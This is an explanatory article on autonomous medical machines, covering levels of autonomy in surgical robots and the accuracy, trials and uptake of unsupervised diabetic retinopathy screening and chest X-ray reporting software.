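# Autonomous medical machines: diagnosis and surgery without human supervision, and the moral concerns they raise

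## What does it mean for a medical machine to be autonomous?

An autonomous medical machine is a device or computer program that reaches a clinical conclusion or carries out a medical action without a clinician first reviewing the individual case. Examples include a program that issues a diagnosis from a photograph of the eye and an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose. Many medical programs and most surgical robots are assistive, meaning they give information or mechanical help to a clinician, who makes the decision.

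Robots reached the operating room long before software began to diagnose on its own. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first surgical robot in 1993. The robot, AESOP, was an arm that positioned the surgeon's camera. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. People call both surgical robots and diagnostic programs "autonomous" without separating three questions: who forms the medical judgment, who acts on it, and who can stop the action.

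### One photograph, two uses

A patient with diabetes visits a family doctor. Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. An assistant photographs the patient's retina, and software turns the photograph into a score that is higher when the disease is more likely.

Suppose two clinics use the same software to calculate a score from the same photograph of a patient's eye. In the first clinic, an eye specialist reviews the photograph and the score and writes the diagnosis, so the software is assistive. In the second, the software compares the score with a fixed cut-off and prints a report with instructions either to see a specialist or to come back in a year. The software is autonomous there because nobody reviews the photograph before the patient goes home.

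IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, works much like the machine in the second clinic. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, it makes its diagnosis on the spot and produces a report with no human review, and only patients with an abnormal result go on to an eye specialist. For X-rays, *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* draws the same distinction between a program that shows a radiologist the probability of an abnormality and one that picks out normal X-rays and writes the reports itself.

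Published accounts differ on how much the retinal software decides. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* describes a system that makes the medical diagnosis alone. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes software that identifies people who need a specialist but does not make a final diagnosis. The second description fits patients with a positive result, because a specialist will examine them. It fits poorly for patients the software clears, because the software's answer is final for them until their next test twelve months later if they see no specialist before then.

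### Who judges, who acts, who can stop it

The American Medical Association (AMA) has had to settle these distinctions because it maintains the codes American physicians use to report their services for payment, and a code has to describe what the software did and what the physician did. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) gave retinal imaging as its example of autonomous software and an electrocardiogram-based assessment of heart risk as its example of assistive software. A middle category, "augmentative," covered software that calculates something new, such as an estimate of blood flow through a narrowed artery. A physician had to interpret both assistive and augmentative outputs and write the report.

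The AMA redrew the definitions in May 2026. Physicians had wanted clearer guidance on when they had to interpret an output and when it could stand by itself, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Under the revised text, AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, the category depends on the output and on its role in the patient's care. Autonomous software now comes in three levels:

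- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician has to accept or reject it.
- At Level II the software is about to act, and a physician gets a reasonable opportunity, for instance through an alert, to cancel the action first.
- At Level III the software starts the treatment itself, and the treatment continues unless a physician intervenes.

The software produces the judgment at every level, but the levels differ in who acts on it and in what happens when a busy physician does not respond. At Level I, nothing happens to the patient until the physician acts, while at Level III, the treatment continues unless the physician stops it.

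Engineers say a human is *in the loop* when they approve each decision before it takes effect, and *on the loop* when they watch the system as a whole and can stop it. A physician is in the loop at Level I but on the loop at Level III, where they typically review many interventions together to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals. This supervision can protect future patients without protecting the current one. For example, a clinic that audits its retinal software every month has a human on the loop, but the audit comes too late to change the report a patient took home three weeks earlier.

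### Other meanings of the word

Robotics engineers use "autonomous" to describe how a machine handles change, which has little to do with supervision. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) calls a machine autonomous if it copes with large changes by making a new plan from what it senses. It distinguishes this from an automatic machine, which behaves predictably, following a set procedure with small corrections, and fails if conditions change too much.

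Laser surgery to correct eyesight is largely automatic in this sense. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then run a programmed sequence, as *Surgery 4.0* describes. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental machine that has sewn together the cut ends of a living pig's bowel, is closer to autonomous. It tracks fluorescent markers in the tissue, calculates where the stitches should go, and adjusts the plan as the bowel moves (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019, *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*).

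A machine can be autonomous in the engineering sense but not the clinical sense, or the reverse, so its flexibility is a poor guide to whether anyone is checking it. STAR replans as it works, but a surgeon supervises it and can correct the position of its stitches. An insulin pump follows fairly simple rules, so an engineer might call it automatic rather than autonomous, but no clinician reviews each dose before the pump delivers it.

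In philosophy, moral autonomy is the capacity to weigh reasons, choose, and answer for the choice. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that no surgical robot, existing or now in prospect, has this capacity, and that these machines have no moral duties and cannot sensibly be blamed or punished. The duties fall on doctors, hospitals, engineers, manufacturers and insurers. Patient autonomy is a person's right to decide what happens to their own body, which doctors respect by obtaining informed consent. A hospital that hands a decision to software without telling the patient may increase the machine's autonomy while reducing the patient's.

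### A six-level scale for surgical robots

Self-driving cars had a published scale of automation by 2014, but surgical robots had nothing comparable. In *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy, which much of the later literature adopted. The table gives an example of each level and the stage that example has reached. Most of the examples come from Attanasio and colleagues, and the biopsy robot is from Lee and colleagues.

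| Level | Who does what | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement | The da Vinci system, whose instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements at a console | Routine use |
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon moves the tool; the robot guides or restricts it | Mako, an arm for joint replacement that constrains the tool's motion | On the market |
| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon specifies a task; the robot performs it | AquaBeam: the surgeon outlines the prostate on an ultrasound scan, and a water jet removes the tissue | On the market |
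| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan; the surgeon chooses or approves | iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide | Cleared by the FDA |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A robot that found a hidden lump by touch, cut it out and glued the wound | Laboratory, on artificial tissue; half the attempts succeeded |
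| 5. Full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation with no human | None | Not achieved |

The surgeon stops holding the instrument at the step from Level 1 to Level 2. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* gives an example from dentistry. With a Level 1 robot, the dentist holds the drill throughout while the robot steadies it and limits where it can move. A Level 2 robot drills the jaw to a plan while the dentist supervises. Level 3 robots also take over some of the planning, working out the details of the task from scans or live images, whereas a Level 2 robot needs the surgeon to supply them. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* that nobody has reached Level 5.

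A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, divides the work more finely into four functions, which are generating the options, selecting one, executing it, and monitoring the result. This division helps describe machines that share these functions with a person, such as the robotic assistant designed in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026). The robot generates options, monitors the tissue and makes small movements, but it selects only minor details, within limits that people approved beforehand. The surgeon selects the task and can override the robot at any moment.

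Lee and colleagues use these functions to define their own version of the six levels. Even a Level 4 robot, which both generates and selects the plan, needs the surgeon's approval before it proceeds. Only a Level 5 robot proceeds without approval. Lee and colleagues found no robot above Level 3 among those that the FDA had cleared. The retinal software in a family doctor's clinic is more autonomous than any of these robots in one respect, because it works without a clinician first reviewing the individual case.

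### What a single number leaves out

Experts disagree about which level to assign a given robot. Several companies have built robots that mill a cavity in bone to receive an artificial joint. Ficuciello and colleagues put one of these robots, ROBODOC, at Level 2. Lee and colleagues put another, TSolution One, at Level 3 because its software designs a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0* rates robotic bone milling as a Level 4 action. Some of these differences may reflect real differences between products, but the Level 4 rating is hard to reconcile with the 2017 definition, which requires the robot to make medical decisions. A robot that follows a plan the surgeon has validated makes few such decisions. Ratings also differ at the bottom of the scale. The da Vinci system belongs at Level 0 in the 2017 scheme but at Level 1 for Lee and colleagues, who keep Level 0 for operations without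 a robot.

Even if everyone agreed on a robot's level, the number would not show how large the task is or how badly an error could hurt someone. Lee and colleagues rate each robot by the most autonomous thing it can do, and their Level 3 includes a bone-milling robot, a prostate biopsy robot and a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants. A spoiled hair graft is a nuisance, but a wrong cut in the thigh bone may leave the patient with an artificial hip that does not fit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that risk depends on the procedure.

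The level number also doesn't show how much time the supervisor has. Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC with STAR, which they treat as both performing tasks at Level 2. Bone is rigid, so the robot can measure it precisely and predict what it will meet. Bowel shifts with breathing and blood flow, so the surgeon watching STAR has to look more often and judge whether the robot is responding sensibly to each shift. A stop button is little use to a surgeon who lacks the time or information to know when to press it. Ficuciello and colleagues borrow an example from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but has very little control.

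They also consider the opposite problem, in which waiting for a human harms the patient. When an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, bursts, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. For such cases they propose an extra level between Level 3 and Level 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which a robot would plan and carry out a narrow emergency task with no one able to veto it. This placement is odd, because a surgeon still supervises at Level 4, and it shows that the scale combines the size of the task and the amount of supervision in a single ranking. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a broader framework for evaluating clinical robots, which defines the boundaries of the task and assesses safety, workflow integration and human factors as well as autonomy.

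### How to measure whether the machine is right

None of these schemes measures how often a machine is right. The usual measures for a diagnostic program compare its answers with those of a more reliable examination. In a hypothetical test of the retinal software on 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 have eye disease that needs a specialist.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
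| Software clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive. If 90 out of 100 do, sensitivity is 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative. If 810 out of 900 do, specificity is also 90%.

A patient who receives a report wants to know how likely it is to be right. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 90 out of 180, so half of the people the software sends to a specialist do not need one. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who do not have the disease. Here it is 810 out of 820, or 98.8%, and the other ten have a disease that has gone undetected.

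Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of people who have it, then:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it would clear 660 people, 30 of them wrongly. Its negative predictive value would fall to 95.5%, and a cleared patient's chance of having the disease would rise from about 1 in 82 to 1 in 22. A bad test can also have a high negative predictive value. In the original group, a program that cleared all 1,000 people without examining any photographs would have a negative predictive value of 90% and a sensitivity of zero.

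The last term is the *operating threshold*, the score at which the software switches from "clear" to "flag". Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity in the original group to 97% and cut specificity to 75%, the software would miss three people instead of ten and wrongly flag 225 instead of 90. For each extra case found, there would be about 19 more unnecessary visits to a specialist.

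The threshold matters more when the software works alone than when a specialist reads every photograph, because a specialist can look again at a borderline image and overrule the score. Without a specialist, the threshold determines which report the patient receives, so whoever set it has already decided, for every patient, how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

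## How does a machine diagnose eye disease with no doctor reading the image?

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks adults with diabetes for one condition, more than mild diabetic retinopathy. "More than mild" means either retinal damage at level 35 or above on the ETDRS scale, which eye researchers use to grade it, or macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The FDA authorised the software for people aged 22 or over who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy.

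### From photograph to diagnosis

A nurse or medical assistant runs the examination. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to the authorisation. The operators in that trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. The operator takes two photographs of each eye with a desktop camera. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

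An image-quality algorithm checks within seconds whether the four photographs show the right part of the retina with good enough focus, colour and exposure. If they fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient drops that widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. About 65% of the trial's participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops. If the photographs are still too poor, the software gives no diagnosis and the patient needs a specialist's examination.

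Once the photographs pass, separate detectors search them for the signs that eye doctors use: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from labelled examples. The developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. A separately trained model combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient, and a threshold the developers set in advance turns that result into "detected" or "not detected".

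The developers used separate detectors instead of training one network to go straight from photograph to diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that because the detectors partly overlap, a small flaw in the image is less likely to change the diagnosis. They also expect less racial bias, because a haemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy in a patient of any race. In the trial, accuracy did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity or sex.

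### The trial behind the authorisation

IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, and the lead author founded the company. An outside firm locked the software before the study began and kept IDx away from the software and the results until the data were final.

Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. After clinic staff had taken their pictures, a certified photographer took a second set covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan that measures its thickness. Three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs without knowing the software's results.

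The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The reported sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% differ slightly from these raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which adjusted the specificity because the trial had deliberately recruited extra people with high blood sugar. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the sensitivity beat a target of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial's formal criterion for success was only to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

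Another 73 people completed the procedures but were not included in the main calculation. Forty of them lacked a complete grading from the experts. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all forty, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. The other 33 had photographs too poor for the software to use, and ten of those people had the disease. The software did not diagnose these ten, but they do not count as misses because a clinic would refer them.

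Most of the 25 people the software missed had the mildest disease that counted as a case. It flagged everyone at severity level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which fragile new vessels grow. The photographs showed disease that immediately threatened sight in only one of the 25. Thickness scans revealed more cases of macular oedema. Counting those cases, the software missed four of 51 people with sight-threatening disease.

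The machine also did not flag some other eye conditions, because its task was to detect retinopathy. Six of the people it cleared had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six would have had some form of glaucoma. Another 13 had deposits or thinning that can signal macular degeneration. A patient told that the eye test was negative may well think it ruled out these conditions too.

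An eye doctor might have noticed them, but doctors also miss retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. This comparison is indirect because the trial did not test doctors alongside the software, but it suggests that the machine should be judged against an ordinary, imperfect examination.

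### Newer systems and smaller cameras

EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, received FDA clearance in 2020. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) gives its sensitivity as 96% and its specificity as 88%. A later analysis that pooled several studies found a similar sensitivity (95%) but a lower specificity (81%), according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025).

AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three studies of the system, which the FDA had relied on years earlier to clear it. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, AEYE Health, and the first author is its chief executive. The table compares their results with those of LumineticsCore, including results from a 2024 trial with a cheaper handheld camera (Abràmoff, Lavin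 and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

| Study and camera | Photographs per eye | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity | Needed eye drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, desktop | 2 | 900 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 24% |
| LumineticsCore, handheld | 1 | 626 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 16% of eyes |
| AEYE-1, desktop | 1 | 517 | 93% | 91% | 12% |
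| AEYE-2, handheld | 1 | 317, all from AEYE-1 | 92% | 94% | 10% |
| AEYE-3, handheld | 1 | 362 | 93% | 89% | 10% |

AEYE-DS looks better than IDx-DR, but the evidence is weak. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report a total of 1,210 patients, but they count the AEYE-2 participants twice, so fewer than 900 different people took part. Few of them had the disease. The percentages for AEYE-1 imply that 57 people had retinopathy and the software detected 53 of them. With so few cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 97% and overlaps the one for IDx-DR. None of these studies tested both systems on the same patients.

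The handheld LumineticsCore trial shows how much a camera can limit the software. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Expert readers who saw only the same photographs missed all 14 and nine more, mainly because the damage lay outside the picture.

In the same trial, the software's measured sensitivity depended on which images the experts used. Measured eye by eye, it was 97.3% against experts who read the same handheld photographs as the software, and 79.6% against experts who had the wider photographs and the thickness scans. A published sensitivity can therefore be high simply because the experts could not see the disease the software missed. Abràmoff and colleagues had met the same problem earlier, when an almost identical version of IDx-DR scored 97% in a laboratory study where software and experts used the same pictures.

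They defend the less sensitive handheld camera by calculating that it will find more disease in total if clinics test at least 7% more people with it than they would with the desktop camera. This argument is reasonable for a health service that now tests too few people, but weaker for a patient whose clinic could have afforded the desktop camera and whose disease the handheld one misses.

Everyday clinics also struggle to take usable pictures. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists an American programme in which IDx-DR could not grade 35% of the images and a programme in which EyeArt could not grade 29%. Neither programme used eye drops. Newer cameras may help. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a busy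 Israeli clinic where a single operator with an hour's training got a result for 245 of 256 patients without drops.

Independent evidence is scarcer. Researchers working with Britain's National Health Service ran eight retinal systems on more than 200,000 past screening visits. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm's AI system demonstrates high accuracy* reports that one of them, made by the Indian company Remidio, had a sensitivity of 87% for disease that needed a referral and about 97% for proliferative retinopathy. That is close to what IDx-DR achieved in its own trial.

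### What the error rates mean for 10,000 patients

In AEYE-1, 12.3% of the participants had more than mild retinopathy. That is probably closer to the rate in an ordinary clinic than the 24% in the IDx-DR trial, which deliberately enrolled high-risk patients. Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes take a test with IDx-DR's accuracy, and 12.3% of them have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
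|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 1,073 | 816 | 1,889 |
| Software clears | 157 | 7,954 | 8,111 |
| Total | 1,230 | 8,770 | 10,000 |

The negative predictive value is 7,954 ÷ 8,111, or about 98%, so roughly one cleared patient in 52 has the disease. Of the 1,889 people who go to a specialist, 816, or 43%, do not need to. If specialists never made a mistake, sending all 10,000 people to them would avoid all 157 misses, but it would take more than five times as many appointments. With no test and no specialist visits, all 1,230 cases would go undetected.

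Patients are supposed to repeat the test every year, which gives the software another chance to catch what it missed. But one year's result is unlikely to be independent of the last. When Dvey-Aharon and colleagues had the same operator repeat the AEYE-DS test on the same people, the answers agreed about 99% of the time, so an eye that produces a false negative today would probably produce another tomorrow. If each year's result were independent, the software would miss only about 20 of the 157 people a second time and about three a third time, but the real numbers are probably higher.

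A yearly test therefore helps mainly because the disease changes. A missed patient is safe if a later test detects the growing damage before it harms their sight. This seems likely for most of the people IDx-DR missed in its trial, since they had level 35 disease and the software caught everyone at level 43 or above. Macular oedema is the main exception, because it can appear at any stage of retinopathy and threaten sight while the rest of the retina looks nearly normal.

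Abràmoff and colleagues (2024) report that, without treatment, a patient with a positive result has about an 11% chance of moderate or worse vision loss within a year and about a 35% chance within three years. After a negative result, the risk of such outcomes is below 1.8%. But that figure is an average over everyone the software clears, and the few people with undetected disease face a higher risk than the rest.

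All of this assumes that patients come back, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to the 2018 trial report. If a patient skips later exams because of a negative result, disease that the machine missed could go undetected for years.

### Do more patients get examined and treated?

The best argument for the software is that many patients now get no eye examination at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial called ACCESS, with 164 people aged 8 to 21. Half were examined with IDx-DR at a diabetes clinic visit. The others received a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. The FDA had not cleared the software for this age group, and the founder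 of the company behind it was one of the researchers.

All 81 people in the software group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months. Much of this difference comes from the study's design, because people in the software group were already in the building and the others had to make another trip. The result is still useful because that extra trip keeps many patients from being examined.

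Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of the 25 patients with a positive result later saw an eye care provider, compared with 22% of the referral group. This comparison is weaker because only the patients with a positive result had just been told that they might have eye disease. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software's specificity was about 79%, which implies that around 15 of the 25 had no disease.

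In a Rwandan trial included in a review by Leigh and colleagues, software graded every patient's photographs. The researchers then randomly assigned patients who needed a referral to get their results either immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended a follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group. Across all six studies in the review, patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because some clinics also phoned patients or sent them reminders.

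A larger trial, published in 2026, followed 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that 35.9% of patients who needed a referral reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks of screening with AI, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. Those who went took 11 days on average after AI screening and 37 after standard screening. Patients in the AI group got their result and spoke to a health worker on the spot, while the others waited weeks for a phone call. Still, nearly two-thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks.

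Researchers at Johns Hopkins compared two types of referral to the hospital's eye institute among 3,745 adults with diabetes. African-American patients were more likely to see a specialist if the referral came from the software, according to The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access*. The study used past records from a single health system, so something other than the software may explain the difference.

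These studies count appointments, which matter only if they save sight. The evidence on whether they do comes from a computer model. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, whose abstract the maker of LumineticsCore publishes, estimates that 1,535 people in 100,000 would lose vision over five years with AI screening and 1,625 with examinations at an eye clinic, a difference of about one person in 1,100.

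### How many patients have the test?

American clinics bill for autonomous retinal screening under the code 92229, introduced in 2021, so health records give a rough count of its use. The newest such study, which Hutton describes, used a database covering 62 healthcare organisations. Between 2021 and 2023, only 3,440 patients had the test, about 0.09% of patients with diabetes. The rate barely moved, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. The use of older remote services, in which people read the photographs elsewhere, rose by 185% over the same period, so clinics were evidently willing to photograph their patients' eyes, but most still sent the pictures to a human.

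The database does not represent the whole country, and the figures are now three years old. Companies describe wider use since then. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's claim that over 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, and AEYE Health (2026) reports that dozens of hospitals and health systems use AEYE-DS. Neither figure measures how many patients take the test, and a clinic may own a camera it rarely uses. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023), written by employees of the maker of LumineticsCore, followed four health systems for a year. Their combined total rose from 89 examinations a month to 174, or about two per working day in each system.

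Low payments partly explain the slow start. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid $45.75 for the test in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. At that price, the average system in Goldstein and colleagues' study would bring in about $2,000 a month, which would have to cover the software, the cameras and the staff's time.

The savings also go mostly to patients and their caregivers. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a Canadian study that modelled the costs of using EyeArt, based on 202 patients at one practice. The cost per diagnosed case was 52% lower than if the family doctor had sent everyone to an ophthalmologist. About 98% of the saving was in patients' and caregivers' time, travel and lost income, while the direct cost of care hardly changed.

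To use the test, a clinic also has to identify the patients who are due, find room for the camera, take the photographs and arrange referrals. In two of the systems that Goldstein and colleagues followed, use stayed low until a senior clinician took charge of the project. One of them then went from 8 examinations a month to 95. Fear of lawsuits may matter less here than with other medical software, because the maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability for misdiagnosis.

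The United States also has no central programme that invites people with diabetes to be screened, whereas England has had one since 2003. By 2017–18 the English programme was screening 2.2 million people a year, 82.7% of those invited, with human graders reading the photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. In such a system, software would mainly replace readers who already do the job well. It would be more useful to a patient whose family doctor has a camera but no one to read the pictures, provided the clinic can afford to run it and a specialist is available when the result is positive.

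## Are X-rays and mammograms already reported without a radiologist?

Some chest X-rays are already reported without a radiologist, although the public evidence comes mainly from one clinic in Lithuania and the company that makes the software it uses. In September 2026, a German company obtained European certification for unsupervised reporting of mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer, but no screening programme is known to have switched the function on.

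Radiology departments want this software because human readings take up scarce time and often come late. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays had waited more than 30 days for a report. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal, according to the Berlin software company Vara. Software that reported the normal images could free radiologists to read the others sooner. But it would also take away a human reading that patients now get, whereas many people who take the retinal test at a family doctor's would otherwise have had no examination.

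### How the software chooses which images to clear

In autonomous triage, software scores each new image for signs of disease. If the score falls below the operating threshold, the software reports the image as normal and sends the report to the doctor who requested the X-ray. The remaining images go to a radiologist as before. In the version that Nash and colleagues propose for the UK, the doctor can still ask a radiologist to review an image that the software reported as normal.

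In this arrangement, a miss can do serious harm because nobody in the radiology department will see the image. A false alarm only sends a radiologist an image they would have read anyway. Developers therefore set the threshold for flagging an image very low, and the software passes most of the normal images to a radiologist along with the abnormal ones.

Louis Plesner and colleagues at Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen measured this trade-off in 2024, using chest X-rays of 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), they adapted a commercial program that gives separate probabilities for 85 findings. They used the highest of these, after rescaling, as the image's score, so one suspicious finding was enough to send the image to a radiologist. Two chest radiologists who had not seen the scores judged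 1,231 of the images abnormal and 730 normal.

*AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024) gives the results as percentages at three thresholds. The counts in the table follow from those percentages.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images cleared by mistake | Share of all images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 of 730 | 1 of 1,231 | 9% |
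| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 of 730 | 12 of 1,231 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 of 730 | 25 of 1,231 | 21% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second clears 165 more normal images but adds 11 mistakes, or one for every 15 images. Moving from the second to the third clears only 41 more and adds another 13 mistakes, or one for about every three images. A hospital that tries to save more of its radiologists' time this way soon makes many more mistakes for little extra time saved.

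An earlier study by Plesner's group, from 2023, found a lower yield. At a sensitivity of 99.1%, the software cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28%. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) lists 28% as the share of all X-rays the software sorted by itself, but it is the share of normal X-rays it cleared. The software cleared about 8% of all 1,529 images in the study.

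### Why the machine has to be more sensitive than a radiologist

In the 2024 study, the hospitals' radiologists had also missed abnormalities, originally reporting 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays as normal, a sensitivity of 87.2%. Plesner and colleagues then set the software's threshold so that it missed 158 as well, and a chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing which were the software's. A miss was "critical" if the radiologist would have phoned the patient's doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew of the finding, or asked for a follow-up scan.

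The software made critical misses on 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays (about 27), compared with 1.1% (about 14) in the radiologists' reports. Plesner's explanation is that radiologists know why the patient is having the X-ray, while the software doesn't have that information. A radiologist who reads "cough and weight loss" on the request form will look harder for a tumour.

So the software needs a higher sensitivity than a radiologist to be equally safe. According to Gotkine, the software's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level once its sensitivity reached 95.4%, and its sensitivity is higher than that at all three thresholds in the table. On this measure, the software at those thresholds was at least as safe as the hospitals' existing reports.

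That average includes some patients who would have done worse. In an X-ray published by RSNA, a 67-year-old woman's tumour resembled a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The software would have cleared her at the 98.0% threshold, but not at 99.0%.

### One in 2,000 or one in 400?

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at five National Health Service (NHS) sites in Britain. For a year, a commercial program called Annalise CXR scored 63,083 chest X-rays while radiologists reported them as usual. The program classified 12,422 (about 20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the disagreements between the software and the radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

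Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. They divide the 31 misses by all the X-rays in the trial, including the 50,661 that the software would have sent to a radiologist. Among the 12,422 that it would have cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. A hospital can use the first figure to estimate its total errors, but the second is the one that matters to a patient who receives an automatic report.

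The true number of misses is probably higher than 31 because, as in some of the retinal studies, the count excludes abnormalities that both the software and the human readers overlooked. There could be a fair number of these if NHS radiologists miss as many abnormal X-rays as the Danish ones did. They would not be a reason to avoid autonomous reporting, since the patient would have received a wrong report either way, but they would mean that fewer of the cleared patients are healthy than the trial suggests.

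A British test of ChestLink, a rival program made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, produced a similar result. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the researchers compared 82,761 X-ray reports with the software's results. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, including 426 in which the clinician had reported an abnormality. Only 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant, which is 0.15% of the cleared X-rays.

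As with the retinal test, these rates depend on how common disease is among the people tested. Vasilev and colleagues include a study of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, where only about 1.5% of applicants had an abnormal X-ray. The software cleared 71.5% of 1.3 million images, including 749 that were abnormal. Its sensitivity of 96.2% was lower than at any of the three Danish thresholds, but only about one in 1,250 of the people it cleared had an abnormality.

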